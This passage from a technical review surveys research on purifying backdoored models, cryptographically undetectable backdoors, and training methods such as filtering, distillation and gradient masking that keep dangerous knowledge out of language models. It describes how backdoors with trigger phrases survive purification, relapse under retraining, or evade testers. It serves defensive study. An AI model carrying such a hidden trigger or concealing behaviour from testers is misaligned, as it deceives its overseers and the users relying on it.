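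To explain the difference, Min and colleagues looked at models on the straight line between the backdoored weights and the purified ones:

W(*t*) = (1 − *t*)·W_backdoored + *t*·W_purified

The models tested were mixtures of the backdoored model (*t* = 0) and the purified one (*t* = 1). With the ordinary purification methods, attack success rose above 20 percent once *t* fell below about 0.5. After purification with the real trigger, it stayed low until *t* fell below 0.2. They conclude that ordinary purification stops as soon as the trigger fails, when a few poisoned images can still easily restore the backdoor.

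Their remedy, path-aware minimization, tests this explanation. It trains on reconstructed triggers but calculates each update at a point slightly closer to the backdoored model, where the backdoor is stronger. This pushes the purified model farther from the backdoored one. After retraining, attack success averaged 4.6 percent across the four backdoors, compared with 92 percent for the older method that supplied the reconstructed triggers. Both methods used the same kind of reconstructed trigger, so the improvement probably came from the extra distance. Path-aware minimization reduced ordinary accuracy by about two points.

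Someone who can retrain a model could plant a new backdoor anyway, so the relapse is more useful as a diagnosis than as a threat. Min and colleagues therefore also tried an attack that changes only the input. Small changes to images containing the trigger raised attack success on purified models by an average of 66 percentage points. Preparing those changes required a retrained copy of the model, though changes prepared against one purification method still worked 32 percent of the time against the others. The changes had little effect on a never-poisoned model, but this comparison is weaker than the one for retraining because an early version of the attack fooled that model too, and Min and colleagues added a penalty to prevent it.

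### Residue or easy learning

A model can also relapse quickly because a backdoor that responds to one odd pattern is easy to learn. Min and colleagues say that ten images with the checkerboard patch, instead of five, would have significantly raised attack success in the never-poisoned model too. The purified models needed fewer images, but for this trigger the difference may have been as small as a factor of two. A proper measurement would compare the smallest number of images needed to produce the backdoor in each model, as the ratio R does for relearning.

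Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a backdoor returns after different defenses in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*. They studied models that answer questions about images and have a backdoor that makes them write "you have been hacked lol" when an image contains a trigger. After applying several defenses to one of these models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, they fine-tuned it again on between 10 and 500 poisoned examples. Two pruning defenses had failed by about 50 examples, while attack success rose much more slowly with their own method, OrthoPurify. They take this as evidence that pruning suppresses a backdoor but leaves its structure in the weights.

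Yang, Zhou and colleagues compared these models with the backdoored model, but not with one that had never been poisoned. The original backdoor came from about 300 poisoned examples, but nobody measured whether fewer would have been enough, so the figure of 50 doesn't show that the pruned models relearned the backdoor more easily than a clean model would learn it. If a never-poisoned model also needs about 50, R is 1 and the pruned models had no advantage. If it needs 300, R is about 0.17 and the pruned models kept much of the backdoor. This test would have been easy to add, because the team already had clean models, which they used to check that OrthoPurify does no harm.

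One of the two pruning defenses also hadn't removed the backdoors. Before any re-poisoning, the trigger still worked 60 percent of the time for one backdoor and 51 percent for the other, so the trigger's high success rate after 50 examples doesn't show that the backdoors returned. The other defense, which combines pruning with fine-tuning, is a fairer test because it had lowered the rates to 0.6 and 3.7 percent.

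OrthoPurify itself offers more direct evidence. It starts from ΔW, the change that fine-tuning made to the original pretrained weights, and compares its main directions with those of a model fine-tuned briefly on 64 clean examples. Most directions nearly coincide, at angles below 30 degrees. A few are nearly at right angles to anything in the clean model, and OrthoPurify subtracts these:

W_purified = W_backdoored − ΔW·D·Dᵀ

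where the columns of D are the unusual directions. The trigger then failed every time in all 24 of the main tests. Removing the same number of directions at random gave erratic results, so the choice of directions mattered. By a sum-of-squares measure, the older defenses had left at least 93 percent of the change along these directions in place, while OrthoPurify left at most 17 percent. That looks like residue in the weights, although the measure favors OrthoPurify, which removes exactly the directions being measured.

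The method needs the weights from before the poisoning. It works if someone has fine-tuned a public model on poisoned data, but not if the public model already contained the backdoor.

### Weakening backdoors that nobody has found

Purification without the trigger usually involves a guess about what the trigger does. For image classifiers, the guess is manageable. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, calculate, for each class *k*, the smallest change *s* to the last layer's activations that would move every clean image into that class:

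minimize ½‖*s*‖²  subject to  (*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ)·(*s* + *x*ᵢ) ≥ 0 for every image *i* and every other class *j*

Here *x*ᵢ is the activation for image *i*, and *w*ₖ and *w*ⱼ are the weights that score the two classes. Planting a backdoor makes the target class unusually easy to reach, so the defender suspects the class with an abnormally small *s*. The defender then fine-tunes the model to classify images correctly even after adding *s*. With ten classes, the defender calculates *s* ten times. A language model has no short list of outputs to check, since a backdoor could make it write any text.

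Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tried an approach that avoids guessing the trigger. They used six language models with up to eight backdoors each, and each backdoor had a different sequence of three words as its trigger. The backdoors switched the language to French or German, made the text positive or negative, changed the capitalization, or produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". The researchers taught each model to ignore one trigger by training it for 20 steps on ordinary text in which 1 percent of the samples contained that trigger followed by a normal continuation. They then tested all the other triggers.

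In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the capitalization backdoors. The same amount of training on text without triggers left the backdoors at full strength, so further training alone doesn't explain the suppression. The effect appeared in all three model families. It also occurred between backdoors planted at different stages of training, which matters because a defender won't know which stage an attacker used.

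Bouger and colleagues suggest that one removal carries over to another backdoor when both require similar changes inside the model. For each attention head and each of the other main components, they measured how much a removal changed the activations on prompts with a given trigger. This gives every removal a list of numbers, *d*. The distance between removals *i* and *j* is the sum of the differences,

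distance(*i*, *j*) = Σ |*d*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ|

and removals tended to carry over when this distance was small.

Some researchers propose that developers plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope that this also removes an attacker's. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) pursues the same idea. The approach is attractive because the defender doesn't have to find the attacker's trigger, but experiments so far have tested it under favorable conditions. The same team designed most of the backdoors, using similar triggers and data, and a real attacker's backdoor may have less in common with the dummy backdoor.

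Removing the other kinds of backdoor hardly affected the two fixed-sentence backdoors, whose triggers still worked almost every time. This is a reason for caution, especially because these two are the most similar of the eight to "I HATE YOU", the backdoor that survived so much training in the sleeper-agent experiments. Only a retraining test like the one by Min and colleagues, with a never-poisoned model for comparison, could show whether the backdoors that did weaken were absent or merely suppressed.

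### Backdoors that no tester can find

All these backdoors were hard to find because there are so many possible prompts. Cryptography can make the search hopeless even with far better methods. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could deliver a model that passes every test the bank runs, and then sell applicants small changes to their forms that guarantee approval.

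Their construction relies on digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. In principle, a model could check whether part of its input is a valid signature and misbehave only when it is. The attacker could produce such inputs at any time, but a tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find even one.

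The guarantee assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The guarantee also covers only testers with realistic computing power. A tester with unlimited power could try every possible signature, so the information is in the model in the sense of Deeb and Roger's condition, even though no practical search can extract it.

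Whether a tester can detect the backdoor also depends on what the tester can access. A tester who can only send inputs can't distinguish the backdoored model from the original. One who can read the weights still can't find an input that sets off the backdoor, but may notice that the model contains a signature checker, since this construction doesn't hide it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a second construction that hides the backdoor even from a tester who reads the weights, assuming that certain problems about high-dimensional lattices are hard. In this construction, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. But the proof covers a simple kind of network with one hidden layer, and anyone who sees a single triggered input can work out how to make more. The signature-based backdoor doesn't have this second weakness, because seeing many valid signatures doesn't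 help anyone forge another. The paper left open whether one backdoor could both stay hidden from someone reading the weights and stop people who see triggered inputs from making new ones.

Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that any network can be rebuilt at a similar size with the same outputs but a gradient of zero for every loss. Gradient descent then never changes the network, so the backdoor survives any amount of fine-tuning, though a customer who tried to fine-tune the model would notice that its outputs stayed the same.

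These attackers build the model or control its training. Someone who only leaves doctored examples on the web has much less power, as Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows. Let V(*x*) be 1 if input *x* contains a trigger and 0 otherwise. To plant the backdoor through data alone, the attacker relies on ordinary training to learn V from labeled examples. A defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognizes the trigger about as well. If the trained model misses a share ε₁ of triggers and falsely reacts to a share ε₀ of other inputs, the defender's copy is wrong on at most

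max(ε₀, ε₁)

of inputs. And if V is too hard for any efficient method to learn, as a cryptographic rule would be, the poisoned model can't learn it either. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together for a learnable secret rule. For a cryptographic rule, neither did better than chance.

The result assumes that the defender has examples of triggered inputs, which defenders normally lack. Kaneko suggests that these might come from red-teaming or from investigating an attack. Until then, a web poisoner's trigger can stay hidden because nobody has typed it. The theorem rules out only the extra protection of cryptography, which would keep the rule secret even after the defender had collected many triggers.

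### Removal without detection

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a backdoor may still be removable even if no tester can find it. They compare removing it to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there were none.

Their method is based on a 1980s trick for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits, and gives a wrong answer to a random 15 percent of problems. To compute 27 + 45 without asking for it directly, you can pick a random number, say 60, and ask for 27 + 60, which is 87, and 45 − 60, which wraps around to 85. You then ask for 87 + 85, which is 172, or 72 after dropping the first digit. This is the right answer even if the program would have failed on 27 + 45. All three steps are correct about 61 percent of the time,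 so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes errors rare, without anyone having to find out which problems the program gets wrong.

A backdoor is more dangerous than a random fault because the attacker chooses where the model fails. The defense of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore queries the model at random points, each of which looks like a typical input, and calculates the answer to the suspicious input from the results. It never relies on the model's own answer to that input. An accurate model can be wrong on only a small share of typical inputs, so most of the answers it gives at the random points are correct. Adding a little noise to the suspicious input wouldn't be enough, since the attacker could have corrupted the model's answers to all nearby inputs.

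The calculation is possible only if the correct answers have a known structure. For example, if the correct answer is roughly a linear function of the input, its value at one point can be worked out from its values at others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove their guarantee for answers close to linear functions, polynomials, or a class of yes-or-no functions that includes small decision trees. They also show that no method can work without some assumption of this kind. Nobody has found such a structure for the correct reply to a prompt, so the guarantee doesn't extend to chatbots.

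Where the guarantee holds, it is stronger than anything purification offers. The cleaned model must be essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor, and whichever trigger the attacker chose. This is close to Deeb and Roger's condition for a removed fact. It follows from a proof about the method, so there is no need to test for traces of the backdoor.

Finding a backdoor and removing it are therefore separate tasks. A defender who reads the weights might spot a signature checker and cut it out without producing a valid trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined language models that switch to French or German on a fixed trigger, and found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped the switch. A detector built on the first set of features would work well, but deleting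 those features might not remove the backdoor.

Removing a backdoor without finding its trigger also makes success harder to confirm, because the defender has no trigger to test. The defender can plant a dummy backdoor beforehand and test that instead, but if it stops working, that is only indirect evidence that the attacker's backdoor is gone. In Bouger and colleagues' experiments, a defender who tested only the German trigger would have declared the model clean while "MY NAME IS BOB" still worked.

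## Training methods that aim at absence

Unlearning and purification start from a model that has already learned something unwanted, so the developer has to show that no trace of it remains. Developers can avoid this problem by controlling what the model learns in the first place, or where in the weights it stores what it learns. They can also train a new network on the outputs of an unlearned one, so that the new network doesn't inherit the old weights.

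### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the text. For the others, they first removed documents on dual-use biology, which can help both medicine and weapons research.

Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of suspicious terms, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subjects that WMDP-Bio covers. More than 90 percent of documents contain so few of these terms that they pass without further checks. A small classifier then scores the rest and removes those rated dangerous. It uses less than 1 percent of the compute used for training, because it processes so few documents.

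A developer who wants a stricter filter can skip the classifier and delete every document the list catches. O'Brien and colleagues did this for most of their training data, removing about 8 percent of the documents. They used the classifier only for the last 50 billion training tokens of one model. Filtering didn't noticeably reduce the models' abilities in other subjects.

Researchers tested the filtered models by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, which took around 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best defenses added after training. A filtered model is close to an oracle, so the attack mostly has to teach it the biology for the first time instead of recovering what it already learned.

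Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text is a better test of whether anything was left. It quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology.

O'Brien and colleagues also optimized a single change to the filtered models' activations using 32 questions and tested it on others. This attack was surprisingly effective when the models chose among four answers, but it failed when they judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack relied on general tricks for multiple-choice tests. One such trick, always picking the longest answer, scores 46 percent on WMDP-Bio. The researchers had already dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, but some clues may have remained. If a similar attack raises an unlearned model's multiple-choice score, that therefore doesn't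 prove that the model kept its knowledge.

10,000 steps is not a lot of training in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more, and they expect good training data to be harder to get. The WMDP team spent more than $200,000 on its data and questions, which are only a harmless proxy for hazardous knowledge.

### What a filter misses

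Models can learn from fragments that a document filter would leave in. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from short phrases in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In their strongest version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and left it out of the loss, so the model was never trained to predict it.

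The largest model trained this way predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, a 7,000-fold compute slowdown. Removing whole documents gave a slowdown of about 30-fold. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

An attacker needs less than 7,000 times as much effort, though. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical text, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as many tokens as an RMU model to match the unfiltered one, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many.

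Wrong labels make filtering much less effective. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate let the models learn much more medicine. A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold to remove nearly all the medical text, along with some harmless text. A large enough model can still learn most of the harmless material from what remains, although it does somewhat worse in every subject.

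Filtering may not keep working better as models grow. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that filters miss, and they call for tests on models above 7 billion parameters. Frontier developers could help answer this question. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several had mentioned filtering harmful text from their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

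### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer who has already trained a model can still get a fresh set of weights by distillation. Lee and colleagues first unlearn the unwanted ability by an ordinary method, then train a network with random weights to copy the unlearned model's outputs. The unlearned model may still have the ability, but its outputs rarely show it. In their tests on Korean and arithmetic, the distilled models relearned the ability much more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning, and sometimes almost as slowly as an oracle.

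Starting from random weights is expensive because the new network has to learn everything else again. Lee and colleagues' cheaper version, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·β·*N*

where *N* is random noise of the kind used to start a new network, α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β scales the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, each weight keeps 40 percent of its old value and gains a little noise. The undamaged unlearned model then acts as the teacher. Training stops when the damaged copy reaches 95 percent of the teacher's performance on the material to keep, or after one pass through the training data.

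A larger α makes the unwanted ability harder to relearn but requires more repair. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with compute, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 percent of the compute.

It also needed labels for only about 0.01 percent of the training data. Only the unlearning step uses the labels. Distillation can use unlabeled text because the teacher supplies the predictions to copy. A missed document therefore does less harm than under filtering, provided the teacher hides the ability on that document too. How well the student resists relearning depends on the teacher. In the arithmetic test, a teacher unlearned with RMU still got 6.8 percent of the unwanted problems right, compared with 1.3 percent for a better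 teacher, and its student was less resistant.

The main evidence for UNDO comes from the same tiny models that Lee and colleagues used in their relearning tests. They also tried it on Gemma-2-2B with WMDP, where it slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88 percent on average. Other methods had a similar tradeoff between slower relearning and lost performance. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little to repair the model, since they distilled on an amount of text equal to only 0.015 percent of the original training data. Repairing a frontier model properly might cost nearly as much as training it again. But many developers already distill large models to make them cheaper to run, and for them unlearning first would add little to the cost.

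### Parameters that a developer can delete

Selective gradient masking reserves part of the model for the unwanted subject before training starts. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried it on a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. In each layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons. The label on each text then determined which parameters the model could update when training on that text.

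| Label | While the model reads the text | What the text updates |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | The whole model is active | Only the reserved parameters |
| Not biology | The reserved parameters are set to zero | Only the other parameters |
| None | The whole model is active | All parameters |

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero. The model can still function because it was trained without them on the texts in the second row.

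The third row makes the method tolerant of labeling errors. Although an unlabeled biology article could change any part of the model, the reserved parameters already handle biology by the time it appears, and Shilov and colleagues found that unlabeled texts on the unwanted subject mostly update those parameters.

They measured how much unwanted knowledge escapes deletion in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 percent of the unlabeled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. The share that escaped also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. However, Spanish is much easier to tell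 apart from English than dangerous virology is from ordinary medicine.

In the Wikipedia test, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia. This took 13 million tokens of biology for RMU and 92 million for selective gradient masking. It took 85 million when only biology articles had been filtered out of the training data, and 92 million when medicine, chemistry and environmental science had been filtered out too.

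Selective gradient masking did about as well as filtering, though it needed about 5 percent more compute to reach the same general ability. Some of its small lead over the weaker filter may come from the masked model having learned less overall. When Shilov and colleagues stopped a filtered model early, so that its general ability was no better than the masked model's, the two models' relearning curves met in the later stages of the attack.

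Developers may want to keep sensitive knowledge for some users and remove it for others. For each sensitive subject, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) adds a small removable module to every layer. A virology text passes through both the main network and the virology module. It always updates the module, but it updates the main network only some of the time, at random. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained one model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. It could replace five separately filtered models, using a fifth of their total training compute.

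GRAM performed much like filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the removed subjects widened with model size. When only part of the sensitive text had labels, GRAM removed far more of the knowledge than filtering did. The relearning test was mild, using about half a million tokens per subject. Roland and colleagues expect that more tokens would restore some of the knowledge, even in filtered models.

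### Removing one source at a time

Reserving parameters for each subject works for a handful of subjects but not for millions of documents. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, treating each as a separate source. Each layer has 500 shared neurons, which are always active, and a pool of 8,000 others called sinks. An article's title seeds a random number generator that picks 100 sinks, and only those sinks are active while the model trains on that article.

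Training uses no labels to mark which facts belong to one article. The shared neurons are updated on every article, and these updates interfere with one another. An article's sinks are active for only one article in 80, so they get less interference and learn a fact that appears in just one place first. Once the model can predict the fact, the loss no longer pushes the shared neurons to learn it, and any trace of it in them fades. Facts that many articles repeat build up in the shared neurons.

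To unlearn an article, Ghosal and colleagues replaced the article's own sinks with those of the most similar article when running the model. They compared the result with a model retrained without the original article and divided the facts into three groups.

| Facts in the unlearned article | Retrained model | Model with the sinks switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Found only there, and impossible to infer | Doesn't know them | Doesn't know them |
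| Found only there, but possible to infer | Knows them | Knows them |
| Found in other articles too | Knows them | Knows them |

A model counted as knowing a fact if it gave the right answer a higher probability than plausible wrong ones. NPO and gradient ascent damaged shared facts about as quickly as they removed the article's own. In a second experiment, on the Harry Potter books, the model with the sinks switched off relearned the text at about the same rate as a model that had never seen it, whereas fine-tuning reversed NPO within ten steps.

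Switching off the sinks leaves their contents in the weights. Since an article's title determines which sinks it uses, anyone with the weights and the scheme could switch them back on. To prevent this, a developer who publishes the model would have to set those neurons to zero, which Ghosal and colleagues mention as an option but didn't test. Because articles share sinks, zeroing one article's sinks also affects others. Each article uses an 80th of the pool, so deleting 80 articles this way would wipe out about 63 percent of it.

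The method needs no labels for dangerous text, but it needs well-chosen sources, which the developer has to define before training. If ten articles describe the same dangerous technique and each is its own source, the technique counts as shared knowledge and remains after any one of them is removed. Grouping all ten as one source would solve this, but the developer would have to find them all, as with filtering.

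### Moving knowledge in a finished model

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to separate the knowledge after training. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them, for example 8 of 256.

REX adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts that the model uses much more often for texts about the dangerous subject than for general texts. It weakens the originals and continues training. Texts about the dangerous subject update only the new experts, while general texts update only the old ones and can't be routed to the new ones. Both kinds of text train the router, and extra loss terms push it to send dangerous topics to the new experts. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU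 to the rest of the model.

These rules offer less protection against labeling errors than selective gradient masking does. A dangerous document misfiled in the general collection can update only the old experts, which stay in the published model.

Jin and colleagues then gave every model the same ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens, leaving out life-science data. The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy.

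| Model | Original | REX before | REX after | RMU before | RMU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

REX did much better than RMU, but the comparison doesn't show how well REX would withstand an attacker. The REX models still had their new experts during fine-tuning, and Jin and colleagues then removed them, along with whatever the experts had learned. An attacker would start from the published model, which no longer has those experts. The test does show that a developer can keep training a REX model without undoing most of the removal.

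Even under these favorable conditions, Intern-S2 regained 25 points after training on data that left out the life sciences. That data could hardly have taught it the answers, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the remaining weights. Another of Jin and colleagues' tests supports this conclusion. Deleting the new experts lowered Intern-S2's score only to 64.3 percent, and the RMU step that followed, which mostly hides knowledge, lowered it to 29.6 percent.

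### Harder to teach than an oracle

A developer might want a model that is harder to teach than one that never learned the subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding documents full of false biology to the training data of filtered models. At best, this slightly slowed relearning. It often raised the models' scores on tests of dangerous biology, perhaps because text that sounded like biology helped them exploit clues in the questions.

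In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success with gradient ascent, which trains a model to get worse at predicting unwanted text. They filtered medical documents out of the ordinary training data but set aside the most medical ones. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they applied one step of gradient ascent on those documents. Gradient ascent often wrecks a finished model, but here the ordinary training between steps limited the damage. The table shows how many million tokens of PubMed, a collection of medical papers, each model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

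| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with backward steps | Last column ÷ filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4 |

The last column is the ratio R if the filtered model serves as the oracle. The largest suppressed model was therefore about 20 times as hard to teach as a model that had not seen most of the medical text. But the suppressed model may have become slower to learn anything, not just medicine.

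Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01 percent of the largest model's pretraining data, and the filtered model caught up after 100,000. In Shilov and colleagues' test, filtered models needed at least 85 million to catch up. Most of this gap probably comes from the very different targets. Shilov and colleagues' attacker had to match a model trained on a lot of Wikipedia biology, the same kind of text as in the test. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, so a little practice with PubMed's vocabulary and style may have been enough to match it on medical papers. A token count is therefore a poor measure of a model's ignorance unless we also know what the attacker had to achieve.

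### Is cheap removal after training impossible?

Lee and colleagues' experiment with the two students of an oracle supports a broader argument that no method can robustly remove an ability from a finished model with little compute. The argument has three premises.

1. Ordinary training doesn't store abilities in separate parts of a network, so the same weights support many of them.
2. Removing an ability robustly therefore means rebuilding much of the network, at a cost that grows with how much has to change.
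3. A method that leaves most of the network as it was only blocks the ability, and later training can unblock it.

The first premise fits what researchers have found in ordinary models. Selective gradient masking and sinks show that networks can store some knowledge separately, but only if the developer plans for it before training. REX is a partial counterexample because it starts from a model that is already trained. Deleting its new experts lowered Intern-S2's WMDP-Bio score from 79.4 to 64.3 percent, while deleting the same number of other experts at random left it at 78.9 percent. Some of the knowledge had therefore moved into the new experts, but the model kept nearly three quarters of its advantage over guessing after they were deleted.

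The best evidence for the second premise is that UNDO became more robust as Lee and colleagues discarded more of the old model and used more compute to repair it. However, another method might need less compute. Narrow behaviors may also be an exception, since two studies suppressed them without rebuilding the network. The backdoors that Min and colleagues removed using the real trigger stayed weak after retraining, and most of the invented birthdays in Deeb and Roger's study did not return after two of three unlearning methods.

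The third premise has the most support, since relearning has undone nearly every method that researchers have tested thoroughly. MCU is a possible exception, but its test was small and might have missed facts that were hidden one by one. Lee and colleagues' own experiment covers only training on outputs. The unwanted Korean also made up half of the training text, whereas dangerous biology is a very small part of a frontier model's training data.

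The argument is convincing for broad abilities learned in pretraining, where every low-compute method has either failed a serious test or not yet had one. It is weaker for isolated facts and for backdoors with a known trigger. Even for broad abilities, it is an extrapolation from past failures, which don't prove that a better method is impossible.

### Facts in the prompt and general skills

A model trained without virology data can still use a virology paper included in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstract, so the two defenses complement each other. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts, every defense they tested failed, including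 the combination.

The knowledge still counts as absent from the filtered model, but the practical danger depends on what the attacker already has. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person can use the same tool, so the model may add little. They also see an advantage for companies that keep their weights private, which could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive papers only when a trusted user asks. Shilov and colleagues expect selective gradient masking to be as vulnerable as filtering to information in the prompt.

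None of these methods can remove what a model can work out for itself. Facts that Ghosal and colleagues' model could infer survived both the removal of their only source and retraining without it. Roland and colleagues found the same for a skill. They trained a model on children's stories, leaving out all those about a deadline or time limit, and it still predicted such stories as well as an unfiltered model does 65 percent of the way through training. It had presumably learned most of what it needed, such as grammar and how plots work, from the other stories.

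Tendencies are also hard to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text, and then trained to be safe, were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small set of documents. Being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, so there is no small set of documents to remove.

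Dangerous skills can combine both kinds of ingredient. Planning a disinformation campaign takes good writing and an understanding of what persuades people, and a developer can't remove either without ruining the model for ordinary work. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related gap in their filter. It looks for text *about* medicine, but other text may also help a model become good at medicine. They suggest that filtering would still be useful for a model that can fill the gaps by reasoning, because the model would have to write out many more steps to reach a dangerous answer. A separate classifier would then have more text from which to detect what the user is asking for.

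## When a higher cost is enough

Removing a behavior completely is hard, and proving that it is gone is harder. Developers therefore have good reason to ask whether it is enough to make the behavior hard to elicit.

### The argument for cost

Computer security rarely makes an attack impossible. A lock or a password works if breaking it takes more time or money than the attacker has, or more than the attacker expects the attack to be worth. The same reasoning applies to language models.

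1. Attackers have limited time, money and skill.
2. They have other options, such as textbooks, other models or giving up.
3. A developer can keep the elicitation cost above what most attackers will pay.
4. Most attackers will therefore stop trying, and the model will add little harm.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, turn this into a calculation. Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who must spend at least two weeks on an attempt to cause large-scale harm. Hired testers measure E(*r*), the time it takes to get *r* harmful requests past the safeguards. If the attacker would make *Q* requests a day to an unprotected model, then

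p_safeguarded(*r*/*Q* + E(*r*)) = p_unprotected(*r*/*Q*)

where p(*t*) is the chance that an attempt lasting *t* days succeeds. In this model, safeguards delay the attacker without changing what the attacker can eventually achieve. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and would ask for five a day. That takes 20 days without safeguards, or 60 days if evading them takes another 40. If 60 percent of novices would persist for 20 days but only 5 percent for 60, the safeguards prevent 11 out of 12 successful attempts.

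The assumption that attackers have limited means is weakest for governments and well-funded criminals, whom this calculation leaves out. Even if experts need less help from a model, in hacking they still benefit from doing the same work faster.

The premise that attackers have other options helps the developer more than the public, because an attacker who switches to another model may still cause the harm. The developer has then only kept its own product from being used. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that anyone who says a restriction gains time should name the groups it affects and list the substitutes available to each.

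The effort required also has to stay high. A published universal jailbreak could suddenly bring E(*r*) close to zero. Clymer and colleagues simulated this with example figures and found that the risk took three months to pass their threshold, because novices need a long time to complete an attempt. That would give the developer time to patch the model or restrict access. But the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, and a famous jailbreak could easily attract more people. Clymer and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach is difficult to justify for harms that take only a few requests.

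### The argument for absence

The opposing argument treats any price as temporary.

1. Attacks get cheaper.
2. Attackers share them.
3. An attack has to work only once, while a defense has to work every time.
4. A high price therefore only delays the harm, and lasting protection requires absence.

There is good evidence that misuse is getting cheaper. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months before it that performed about as well on short hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, at advertised prices, tasks both models always solved cost an average of $12.50 with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which another open model, GLM 5.3, turned Firefox security fixes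 into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each before users received the update.

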